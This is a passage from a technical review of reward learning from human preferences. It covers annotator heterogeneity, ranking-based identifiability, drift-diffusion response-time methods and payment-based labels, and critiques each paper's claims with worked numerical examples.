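If the target is the average reward, a developer can tolerate a lot of noise in individual rewards, because independent errors cancel over many people. But rewards fitted to only a few labels per person also have a bias that doesn't cancel. Someone who chooses A with probability 0.9 will choose it ten times out of ten 35% of the time, and the fitted Δ is then infinite. A penalty on large weights keeps it finite but pulls strong preferences towards zero, which shrinks the influence of the people who care most. To reduce this bias, the developer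 needs more labels from each person rather than more people.

Fitting a separate reward to each annotator also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, because someone who knows their reward will be averaged with others' can gain influence by always choosing the same kind of answer. Park and colleagues design a system of costs that makes honesty the best strategy, but it applies to people who report probabilities over several answers rather than choosing one.

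### Groups of similar people

A developer can also fit a reward for each of a few groups, which is a middle option between one reward for everybody and one for each person. Larger groups reduce variance but increase the bias from differences within each group. If nobody knows which group a person belongs to, the developer has to infer it from the labels.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use expectation-maximisation to train a policy for each group of people. The algorithm estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, given their labels and the current policies. It then retrains each group's policy by DPO, weighting every person's labels by these probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

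Suppose one group chooses the first response with probability 0.9 and an equally large group chooses it with probability 0.3. A person who picks it in four out of five such comparisons belongs to the first group with probability 0.92, so their labels are weighted by 0.92 when training the first group's policy and by 0.08 when training the second's. After a single label for the first response, the probability would be only 0.75. With few labels per person, the groups are therefore poorly separated, and some of the bias from pooling remains.

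Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 opinion questions according to their country's polling results. The method's best policy for each country predicted 73.5% of choices correctly on average, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO policy and 74.0% for policies trained with the countries known. The method also produced larger reward margins between chosen and rejected answers, but those may only reflect greater confidence. Because knowing the countries added just one percentage point of accuracy over the single policy, this test left little room for improvement.

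Once developers have the groups, they can target something other than the average reward. Chidambaram and colleagues also combine the group policies into a single policy meant to minimise the largest loss of reward for any group. In the same test, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

A developer who thinks that annotators agree on what is good but differ in care or expertise needs only one reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that a person with characteristics x prefers A with probability

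σ(s(x)Δ).

The scale s(x) can depend on traits such as age or education, and is larger for people who choose more consistently. The method alternates between updating the reward and updating the scale. The loss is convex in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so the proof of convergence requires a starting point close to the true values.

This helps with the earlier mixture of careful and careless annotators, which no single logistic curve could describe. But it can go badly wrong if people want different things. Liu, Lu and Sun allow s(x) to be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. If most people like formal answers and younger annotators reliably prefer casual ones, the model can fit the younger annotators' choices by giving them a negative scale. It then treats each of their votes for a casual answer as evidence that the formal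 one is better. Pooling would at least have counted those votes in favour of the casual answer.

The paper also provides a confidence interval for each reward. If the estimated reward difference between two responses is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0, so it's unclear from the data which response is better. When a language model generates several candidate answers, Liu, Lu and Sun pick the one whose interval has the highest lower bound, instead of the one with the highest estimate. They prove that the expected loss relative to the best choice shrinks as 1/√n.

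These intervals describe variance, and they are valid only if the model of the annotators is right. If the model is wrong, more data will narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

### Adapting to a new person

Policies and rewards fitted to existing annotators may not suit someone new. In the approach of Park and colleagues, the developer can freeze the shared representation and fit only the new person's k weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to adapt to a new person without any retraining. They give a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a few of that person's labelled comparisons as input, and it predicts the next choice.

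A one-layer transformer with linear attention that estimates a person's preferences from their labels is provably biased, even with unlimited data. It averages the person's labels, coded as +1 and −1 and multiplied by the feature differences, and then applies a fixed matrix learned in training. With a single feature whose difference is always 1, the average label is tanh(θ/2), where θ is the person's weight on that feature. The average is 0.46 for a person with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a person with θ = 4. A multiplier that gives the correct θ for the first person gives 2.1 for the second, about half the true value, because the average label can't exceed 1.

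Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only this one architecture, so it doesn't support their claim that adaptation from binary labels is impossible even for expressive transformers. The bias comes from decoding a curved relationship with a fixed linear map. Ordinary logistic regression on enough varied labels from the new person would recover θ, and Chidambaram and colleagues prove that such labels identify it.

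The experiments suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. On simulated people unlike those in training, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% for the one-layer model and from 92.5% to 69.4% for GPT-2, a larger transformer. In a real dataset of 42 people's choices between foods, GPT-2 predicted 58% of a new group's choices after four examples and 63% after sixteen. As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to answer.

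### What rankings of three responses reveal

All these methods need either several labels from each person or knowledge of the person's type. One answer per person is sometimes enough if the person chooses among three responses instead of two.

Suppose three summaries differ only in length, with a feature value of −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long. In one population nobody cares about length. In another, half the people have θ = 2 and half have θ = −2. Every pairwise vote splits 50–50 in both populations, but choices among all three differ:

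| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half want long, half want short | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The medium summary seldom wins in the divided population because each half prefers another summary. When a person chooses one of three summaries, the choice records two of that person's preferences together, whereas anonymous pairwise labels don't show which preferences belong to the same person.

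A series expansion shows what pairs miss. For small reward differences,

σ(Δ) = 1/2 + Δ/4 − Δ³/48 + …

Averaging over people gives the means of Δ and Δ³ but not of Δ², so the votes don't directly reveal the variance. With three options, the probability of each choice does contain squared terms. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options from each person can identify the whole distribution of θ. Their result requires linear rewards, features that vary in every direction around zero, preferences unrelated to which responses a person sees, and a distribution without very heavy tails.

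Under the same linear model, the Δ/4 term makes it possible to learn the average reward from anonymous pairs by comparing similar responses. In the 30–70 population, where Δ is +5 or −1, p* is 0.486. If the two responses differed only a tenth as much, the reward differences would be +0.5 and −0.1, and p* would be 0.519, which correctly favours A. Sampling variance matters more with such a small margin, and about 2,700 labels would be needed to put the vote share two standard errors above one half. A smaller minority with stronger preferences would require even more similar responses. This method also works only if rewards are linear at that scale.

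Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people's rewards for a fixed set of responses follow a joint normal distribution. They want to learn the correlations, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Pairwise comparisons are not enough for this, because with three responses the model has four free parameters but the three possible pairs give only three probabilities. The six possible rankings give five independent probabilities.

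They prove that choices of the best of three responses identify the model for any number of responses. With R responses, estimating all the means and covariances to within ε takes about R²/ε² rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. The guarantee has limited practical use because the number of rankings it requires also includes a factor of the probability of the rarest ranking raised to the power −24, which is 10²⁴ if that probability is 10%.

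Rankings of three responses aren't always enough to identify the types in a population. *MoPLEx* (2026) considers a population of k types, each with its own free score for every response instead of a linear reward. Building on *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), it notes that rankings of m responses don't identify the types when m is at most 2k − 1. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three types need rankings of at least six. In its simulations with three and four types, learning from pairs did no better than random guessing.

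The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. One person's choice can inform predictions about many other responses when rewards are linear, but not when scores are free. Also, a failure of identification means only that some populations can't be told apart. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as they make up a negligible share of all possible parameter values.

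Some developers already collect rankings that are long enough. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which would meet the condition for two types. Splitting such rankings into pairs and pooling them without recording which pairs came from the same ranking loses the benefit of their length.

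## Using response times

Most of the methods in the previous section need information about who gave each label, but response times can help without it. An annotation website can record how long each choice took, and a person who answers quickly probably has a stronger preference than one who hesitates. Researchers have used these times to lower variance when everybody shares the same reward, and to remove the bias from pooling people whose rewards differ.

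### Evidence that builds up to a choice

Both rely on the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts upwards at a rate v if the person prefers response A, or downwards if they prefer B, with random noise added. The person chooses A if the total reaches a boundary at +b first, and B if it reaches −b first. A faster drift in either direction leads to faster answers, and a larger b makes people slower but more consistent.

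Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Compared with pure noise, a drift of v multiplies the probability of reaching +b at time t by e^(bv − v²t/2), and the probability of reaching −b at time t by e^(−bv − v²t/2). The ratio of these two factors is e^(2bv) at every t, so the odds of A over B are also e^(2bv). The person therefore chooses A with probability σ(2bv), which means the Bradley-Terry reward difference Δ is 2bv.

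The same calculation shows that, for one person and one comparison, the choice and the time are independent. On average, the person takes just as long to pick the response they like less as to pick the one they prefer. The time indicates how strong the preference is, but only the choice indicates its direction.

### Lower variance when everyone agrees

Let s be 1 if a person chooses A and −1 if they choose B, and let T be the time they take. When they decide, the total is bs, which must equal the drift vT plus the accumulated noise. The noise averages to zero, so

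v = b × (mean choice) / (mean time).

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds on this identity. It sets b to 1, so that v is the mean choice divided by the mean time, and treats v, which is half the Bradley-Terry Δ, as the reward difference.

Suppose every comparison has a single feature equal to 1, so the only parameter is v. The large-sample variance of an estimate from n choices alone is cosh²(v)/n. Using response times as well makes it 1/(n × mean time), because the variance of the accumulated noise equals the average time over which it accumulates. The table gives these variances multiplied by n, with time scaled so that an indifferent person takes 1 unit on average.

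| v | Δ | Chance of choosing A | Mean time | Variance from choices alone | Variance with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 101.4 | 3.0 |

When v is 3, only about 2 or 3 labels in 1,000 favour B, and an estimate from choices alone depends on that small count. With 1,000 labels, its typical error is 0.32, compared with 0.05 for an estimate with response times. The variance grows exponentially with v when only choices are used, but linearly with response times.

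The gain from response times is much smaller when preferences are weaker. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they all shared one reward and every comparison were equally hard, each would pick the better response with probability 0.84, and a label with a response time would be worth about 1.5 labels without one.

### A loss that tolerates errors in the time estimate

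Few comparisons get enough labels to average their times directly, so a developer has to train a second model to predict the mean time. Call its prediction t̂. The obvious loss is then

(s − v t̂)².

Any error in t̂ goes straight into the reward. If t̂ is 10% too low, the fitted v is 11% too high.

Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with a rough first estimate of the reward difference, ṽ, which can come from ordinary training on choices. Their loss is

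(s − (T − t̂)ṽ − v t̂)².

If t̂ is too low, the recorded times exceed it on average, and the added term compensates. Write t₀ for the true mean time and v₀ for the true drift. For one comparison with unlimited data, the loss is lowest at

v = v₀ + (t₀ − t̂)(v₀ − ṽ)/t̂.

The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two estimation errors, so it disappears if either estimate is right. With v₀ = 1, a t̂ that is 10% too low and a ṽ that is 20% too low give a v of 1.02, compared with 1.11 from the obvious loss. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. For linear rewards, the errors in t̂ and ṽ don't affect the large-sample variance if both shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a much slower rate than the usual n^(−1/2).

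*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had already combined choices and response times in an algorithm that picks which comparisons to ask about. According to Sawarni and colleagues, its guarantee requires many answers to each comparison. Their own guarantee depends only on the total number of labels, which suits preference datasets better.

The loss gave more accurate rewards than training on choices alone in tests on linear rewards, rewards defined by small neural networks, and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons between generated images. The results below come from an additional test with neural-network rewards and 2,000 comparisons, in which the boundary was unknown. Regret is the reward lost by picking the wrong response in new pairs.

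| Measure | Boundary | Choices alone | Obvious loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error | 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret | 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced regret by 15–18%, but the orthogonal loss reduced it hardly more than the obvious one did. The orthogonal loss's advantage was mostly in estimating the size of reward differences.

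None of these tests used human response times. Even for Pick-a-Pic, Sawarni and colleagues replaced people with an existing reward model and simulated choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. The experiments show that the loss works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether people's times carry enough information about their preferences.

### Why the ratio fails when people differ

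Sun and colleagues use the same identity to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. For each example, they average the choices and the times of several annotators who share the same reward, then divide the average choice by the average time. They can't divide each choice by its own time and then average the results, because the average of the ratios differs from the ratio of the averages.

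In the simulations, adding response times raised accuracy on people unlike those in training from 78.3% to 89.1% for the one-layer transformer and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2. Accuracy on people like those in training fell by 5.8 and 2.0 percentage points, respectively. In the real dataset of food choices, GPT-2's accuracy on a new group rose from 63.1% to 70.5% after sixteen examples. This is one of the few results here with real response times, but the dataset is small.

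If a developer pools people with different rewards, the mean choice divided by the mean time is an average of their drifts, weighted by each person's mean time. People with the weakest preferences take longest, so they get the most weight. In the earlier population, where 30% have Δ = +5 and 70% have Δ = −1, the ratio gives a Δ of −0.07, while the true average is 0.8. The ratio always has the same sign as the mean choice, so on a single comparison it always favors the majority's choice. Sawarni and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone shares one reward, apart from differences that the features capture.

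### Weighting each choice by its speed

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, remove this bias by giving each choice a weight w(T) that depends on its time. They choose w so that, for a person with any drift v,

E[s w(T)] = v.

Averaging over people then gives the average drift, whatever the mix of people. If everyone has the same boundary, multiplying by 2b gives the average reward difference. The method needs only one label per person and no record of who gave it.

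To find w, they use the fact that a person's choice and time are independent. The average of s w(T) is therefore the average choice, tanh(bv), times the average weight, so the average weight must be v/tanh(bv). This condition fixes the Laplace transform of w multiplied by the distribution of times for an indifferent person. A Laplace transform determines its function, so only one smooth w works:

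w(t) = Σ (cₖ²/t − 1) e^(−cₖ²/(2t)) / Σ (−1)^k cₖ e^(−cₖ²/(2t)),

where cₖ = (2k + 1)b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For fast answers this is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 1, a choice gets a weight of 9 if it took 0.1, a weight of 3 if it took 0.25, and a weight of 1 if it took 0.5. At a time of 1 the weight is 0.16, and at 2 it is only 0.004.

Adding times distinguishes the 30–70 population from the one in which everyone has Δ = −0.055, which anonymous choices alone can't do:

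| | 30% at +5, 70% at −1 | Everyone at −0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Mean time of choices for A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean time of choices for B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Mean weight of choices for A | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Mean weight of choices for B | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Estimated average Δ | 0.80 | −0.055 |

Choice and response time are independent for each person but not in the pooled data. In the first population, most choices for A come from people who strongly prefer it and decide quickly. The impossibility results for anonymous choices still hold, but only for datasets that contain choices alone.

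The weights increase variance because a few very fast answers have a large influence. When everybody is indifferent, the variance of the weighted estimate is about 3.2 times that of an estimate from choices alone. In the 30–70 population, however, about 140 labels are enough to put the estimate two standard errors above zero, which is the correct sign.

To fit a reward model's last layer, Echenique and colleagues treat each s w(T) as a noisy measurement of the drift and regress it on the features by least squares. The fit converges to the average of people's weight vectors θ. In the limit, picking the response with the highest fitted reward therefore gives the highest possible average reward, which no method can guarantee from choices alone.

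### Estimating the boundary

The weights depend on b, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate b from the fastest answers. Over a very short period, noise moves the evidence much further than drift does, so the frequency of very fast answers depends mainly on the distance to the boundary and hardly at all on preferences.

They measure this frequency with the average of e^(−λT), which for large λ counts only fast answers. Call it L(λ). For a person with drift v,

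L(λ) = cosh(bv) / cosh(b√(2λ + v²)).

As λ grows, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b for any mix of people with bounded drifts. The approach is slow, so they combine two values of λ:

b ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

The subtraction cancels the largest part of the error. With 10,000 labels, λ would be about 28. If the true boundary is 1.25 and everyone is indifferent, applying the formulas to the exact averages gives 1.16 for the first and 1.25 for the second.

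Real estimates are noisier than this. At 4λ, the average from 10,000 labels depends almost entirely on the few fastest answers. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary estimate converges more slowly than the estimate of the average drift.

### Results from simulations and money choices

In simulations, Echenique and colleagues compared their method with a Bradley-Terry fit that ignored response times but was given the true boundary. They varied how preferences differed between people and used up to a million labels for a single comparison and up to ten million for rewards with four features. The Bradley-Terry fit's error leveled off, while their method's error kept falling with more labels. Their method did only moderately worse when the boundary had to be estimated.

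In one simulation, the true boundary was 1.25 and the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. The estimate from choices alone converges to 0.222. This bias is small enough that the extra variance from the weights also matters. Even when the boundary is known, the weighted estimate needs about 2,000 labels before its expected squared error falls below that of the choice-only estimate.

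The test with real data used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of one day to a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model with two features, amount and delay, to each person separately, and took the average of the 98 weight vectors as the target. They drew up to 5,000 choices, ignoring who made each one, and measured how closely each method's estimate matched the direction of the target. The cosine similarity was about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993–0.994 with choices alone.

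These numbers correspond to angles of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees. If differences between options were spread evenly in all directions, the two estimates would misrank about 2.0% and 3.6% of pairs relative to the target. The improvement is real but small in absolute terms. The target is also an estimate from choices, and it includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the influence of people who choose very consistently. Echenique and colleagues say they don't claim to have identified people's true average preference. The experiment does show that human response times can contain useful information about a group's average preference, even if people don't follow the model exactly.

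### People with different boundaries

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but some annotators are more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries vary, the first of their two formulas converges to the lowest boundary in the population, so the weights are wrong for everyone with a higher boundary.

The error can be large. Suppose the estimated boundary is 1 and a careful annotator has a boundary of 1.5. An indifferent person with the higher boundary takes 2.25 times as long on average, so much of the annotator's caution appears in the estimates as indifference. This annotator's weak preferences count only about a third as much as they should. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, they would count about 1.5 times as much as those of somebody with the same drift and a boundary of 1.

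When boundaries differ by task, interface or some other recorded trait, a developer can estimate a separate boundary for each group. Individual differences within a group remain a problem, and one anonymous label per person isn't enough to estimate them.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of annotators who responded at different speeds. A model that used one fixed formula to link response times to reward differences did worse than one that ignored the times. The paper's own method assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences. With 61–83% of the data, it matched a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the full dataset.

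### Reading time and distraction

Recorded response times also include reading time. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes almost two and a half minutes, while the decision itself may take seconds. A 10% error in estimating the reading time would be about 14 seconds, which could be longer than the decision.

Even a small fixed delay can make the boundary estimate badly wrong, because it removes the very fast answers. With a true boundary of 1, 10,000 labels and a delay of 0.1, the two-value formula gives about 2.1. The error grows with more data because λ increases with n. Echenique and colleagues show that combining three values of λ removes the error, but only if the delay is identical for every label. They leave varying delays to future work.

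One suggestion for long responses is to include reading difficulty as an extra feature in the drift. This doesn't really describe a delay, because a change in drift makes a person more likely to choose one of the responses, whereas long texts can slow people down without favouring either.

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that a misjudged delay has only a second-order effect on their orthogonal loss, but the formula for the loss doesn't support this. The loss corrects for errors in t̂ when the recorded times are right. If every recorded time includes an extra 0.1, a well-fitted t̂ includes it too, so T − t̂ still averages zero and the loss doesn't correct for the delay. The fitted v becomes v₀t₀/(t₀ + 0.1), which shrinks strong preferences most, turning a drift of 1 into 0.88 and a drift of 3 into 2.3.

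Delays also limit how well response times can measure extreme preferences. If an indifferent person takes five seconds to decide, someone with Δ = 20 should take half a second and someone with Δ = 100 should take a tenth of a second. Ordinary variation in how fast people click would hide the difference.

Interruptions affect the two methods differently. Suppose 1% of annotators take a break that lasts 100 times as long as a typical decision. The mean time roughly doubles, so the mean choice divided by the mean time roughly halves. One version of Sawarni and colleagues' loss limits the influence of very long times. Echenique and colleagues give such answers almost no weight, so random breaks in 10% of labels would shrink the estimated average by only about 10%.

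Careless fast clicks do more harm to the weighted method than to one that ignores response times. Suppose 1% of annotators click the first response after a time of 0.1, so that each click gets a weight of 9. If the other annotators are indifferent, these clicks raise the estimated Δ by 0.18, compared with 0.02 when times are ignored. They can also lower the boundary estimate. Randomising the order of the responses would turn the shift in Δ into extra variance.

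### Times from language-model comparisons

Echenique and colleagues did not test their method on language-model comparisons, and they write that standard datasets don't yet record response times. MultiPref does record them, and Kaufmann and colleagues used it to test *ResponseRank* on real response times from 227 annotators.

They paired comparisons that the same annotator had judged and that had texts of similar length, and assumed the faster choice reflected the stronger preference. Let Δ₁ be the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses for the faster choice, and Δ₂ the same for the slower one. Training maximises

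e^(Δ₁)/(e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1) × e^(Δ₂)/(e^(Δ₂) + 1).

The first factor favors values of Δ₁ larger than Δ₂, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood for the slower choice. A comparison with no partner contributes only its Bradley-Terry likelihood.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 30 times with each method and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench:

| Information used to order the comparisons | RewardBench 2 |
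|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response times | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Real response times were no more useful than random ones, and both were worse than ignoring preference strength. The ranking method beat the Bradley-Terry fit when comparisons were ranked by agreement between annotators, so the method was not the problem.

Response times in MultiPref had little to do with how clear the preferences were. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The recorded times also include the work of rating separate qualities and giving reasons for choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times might be more informative if annotators only had to choose one of two responses and submit their answer immediately.

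## Asking how much better a response is

If everybody prefers the corrected version of a response, p* is 1 whether the correction fixed a typo or a dangerous medical error, so even a perfect estimate of p* doesn't show which correction matters more. Response times might show it, but in the one test on real chatbot comparisons they did no better than random numbers. A developer can also ask people how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that choices alone are not enough and propose asking people to give the answer in money.

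### Trade-offs between prompts

Their argument concerns a developer who has to choose between whole models. A model gives each prompt x a probability π(y|x) of producing each response y. The developer can rank any two models, and the ranking is transitive and continuous. It also doesn't change if you mix both models with a third in the same proportion. A standard result from economics then implies that the developer ranks models by

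Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x. All rewards share one scale, so a gain of 5 on one prompt is worth five gains of 1 on others.

The labels record only which of two responses to the same prompt the developer prefers. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only these labels can pick the best available model for every possible developer and every set of available models.

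The proof needs two prompts and two models. Model A answers a medical question correctly but leaves a typo in a second reply. Model B avoids the typo but gets the medical question wrong. Consider two possible developers:

| Developer | Value of the correct medical answer | Value of avoiding the typo | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a health service | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Proofreads legal contracts | 0.2 | 100 | B |

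Both developers prefer the correct medical answer to the wrong one and the clean reply to the one with the typo, so they produce identical labels. Training on those labels therefore gives both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More labels don't help, because the two developers agree on every comparison.

Here a single developer labels everything without error, so this does not depend on disagreement between annotators. The earlier impossibility results arose from pooling people with different rewards.

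The theorem depends on which models are available. If some model avoided both errors, the labels would be enough to identify it as the best. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves trade-offs, because the policy has to stay close to a reference model. They found that one DPO run increased the loss on 27 of 100 validation comparisons. This is weak evidence, since label noise could have the same effect. Even a policy that had learned p* perfectly would have a higher loss on comparisons whose single label went against the majority.

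The proof also assumes labels without noise. With noisy labels, a developer could use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the size of a reward difference from how often people choose each response. Whitfill and Slocum reply that these frequencies don't measure importance. Suppose 99% of people prefer the version without a typo and 99.9% prefer the correct medical answer. The fitted reward differences are 4.6 and 6.9, so avoiding two typos would count for more than avoiding one medical error. If the developer cares 100 times as much about the medical error, the fitted rewards are biased, and collecting more choices would not remove the bias.

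They also object that most comparisons have only one label, but this matters less, because a reward model combines labels from similar comparisons.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) had proved a related result a few months earlier in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat training as choosing which of S strategies a model uses on each prompt, when the model can't tell all prompts apart. With noiseless comparisons, every training method has some objective on which the best achievable average reward exceeds the method's by a factor of order √S.

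Noise helps only if it has the right form. Zhao and colleagues also consider people who choose A with probability r_A/(r_A + r_B) instead of σ(Δ). In that case, multiplying all the rewards on a medical prompt by 100 does not change the probabilities, and the worst-case loss grows to a factor of order S.

Comparisons may undervalue checking one's work, which makes an answer to an easy question slightly worse but can prevent a serious error on a hard one. For each of 50 questions, Zhao and colleagues paired two correct answers, only one of which went back over earlier steps. A language model acting as the annotator usually preferred the more direct answer. Since both answers were correct, the test measured the drawback of checking but not its benefit.

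A small amount of numerical feedback can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of numerical judgements it uses per prompt grows only as (log S)².

Another remedy, besides asking for numbers, is to ask which of two improvements matters more. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers choices between responses to the same prompt, not comparisons of improvements. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to identify rewards up to the choice of zero and unit.

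### Training on stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Let w be this amount, positive if the annotator prefers the first response and negative otherwise. They fit rewards by minimising the squared error

Σ (Δᵢ − wᵢ)².

This loss gives each reward difference a target proportional to the stated amount, unlike a fixed margin or weight. They also use it in a version of DPO.

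This method provably selects the best available model if the data cover every pair of responses and the payments equal the true reward differences. The second condition requires a dollar to be worth the same to the annotator however much they have already spent. Random errors in the payments are harmless in the limit if they average to zero for each comparison.

Payments could also remove the bias from pooling people who disagree, although Whitfill and Slocum do not study this. In the earlier population where 30% of people have Δ = +5 and 70% have Δ = −1, suppose everyone states their own Δ as a payment. The average payment equals the average reward difference, 0.8, and about 47 labels put the estimate two standard errors above zero. There is no Jensen gap, because least squares averages the payments without passing them through σ. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone,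 which is doubtful if some annotators are much richer than others.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, some undergraduates and some freelancers, to label more than 25,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The annotators said that stating an amount made each label take roughly 6–10% longer. Each comparison in the training data has one label. On a small separate set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time. They earned bonuses for agreement, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

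In the published example of a high payment, which involves a question about common data structures, an annotator gave a payment of 6.34, after rescaling, for a full answer over one that consisted only of "#NAME?". Spreadsheets display this message when they can't read a formula, so the software used to prepare the data may have destroyed the original answer. Payments for avoiding such damage would be of little use for identifying which model errors matter.

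Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of payments, which has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, contradicts the Bradley-Terry model. But the model assumes logistic noise only in repeated choices on one comparison. Reward differences across comparisons can have any distribution, so the shape of the pooled payment distribution doesn't test the model.

Reward differences learned from payments predicted the payments on held-out comparisons with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than those from ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information about preference strength that choices do not.

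The test favours the model trained on payments, because its training minimised this same error. Nothing in ordinary DPO's training required its rewards to be on the same scale as the payments. If its predictions had been twice every payment, they would have ranked all the comparisons perfectly by strength, but their squared error would have been as large as that of a model that always predicted zero. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to the spread they expected under the Bradley-Terry model, but this doesn't guarantee that DPO's fitted rewards had that spread.

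A fairer test would ignore scale. Kaufmann and colleagues propose one such measure, the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted reward differences. Computing it on held-out payments would show how much ordinary DPO had learned about the strength of preferences.

### Results after training

The most direct test of the theorem used two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on payments put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, and payments were right in 44 of them and choices in 16. (Annotators were apparently indifferent in 12 trials, which counted as correct for both.)

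This is good evidence that stated amounts can help settle trade-offs between prompts, although choices alone were usually enough. The same people gave the payments and the overall verdicts, so the result doesn't show whether one person's payments predict what another person wants. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

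In a second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained two versions of Mistral-7B on labels from a reward model. One version received the exact reward differences and the other only their signs. The first scored 50% higher on average with the same reward model, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second after 14,000. They conclude that payments would be worthwhile even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many labels that way, but these figures support a seventh at most.

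The simulation was close to a best case for numerical labels because they contained no noise. The simulated choices also contained no noise, so their frequencies held no information about strength of preference. If Whitfill and Slocum had drawn each choice with probability σ(Δ), ordinary DPO could have learned something about the size of the differences.

The third experiment used the human labels:

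| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard, wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since payments helped on important comparisons and hurt on style. But guessing would get 50% in the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response people prefer. The two figures for style could come from as few as nine comparisons, with six right in one case and five in the other.

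The gain on Arena-Hard was 2.1 percentage points, which Whitfill and Slocum describe as almost 55% more wins. If the test used the benchmark's usual 500 prompts and the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

The results also varied widely with β. At β = 0.01, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 50% with choices and 65% with payments. At β = 0.25, it was 34% with both, which is worse than guessing. Payments did better than choices at every setting when Whitfill and Slocum weighted comparisons by payment, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

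### What a stated payment measures

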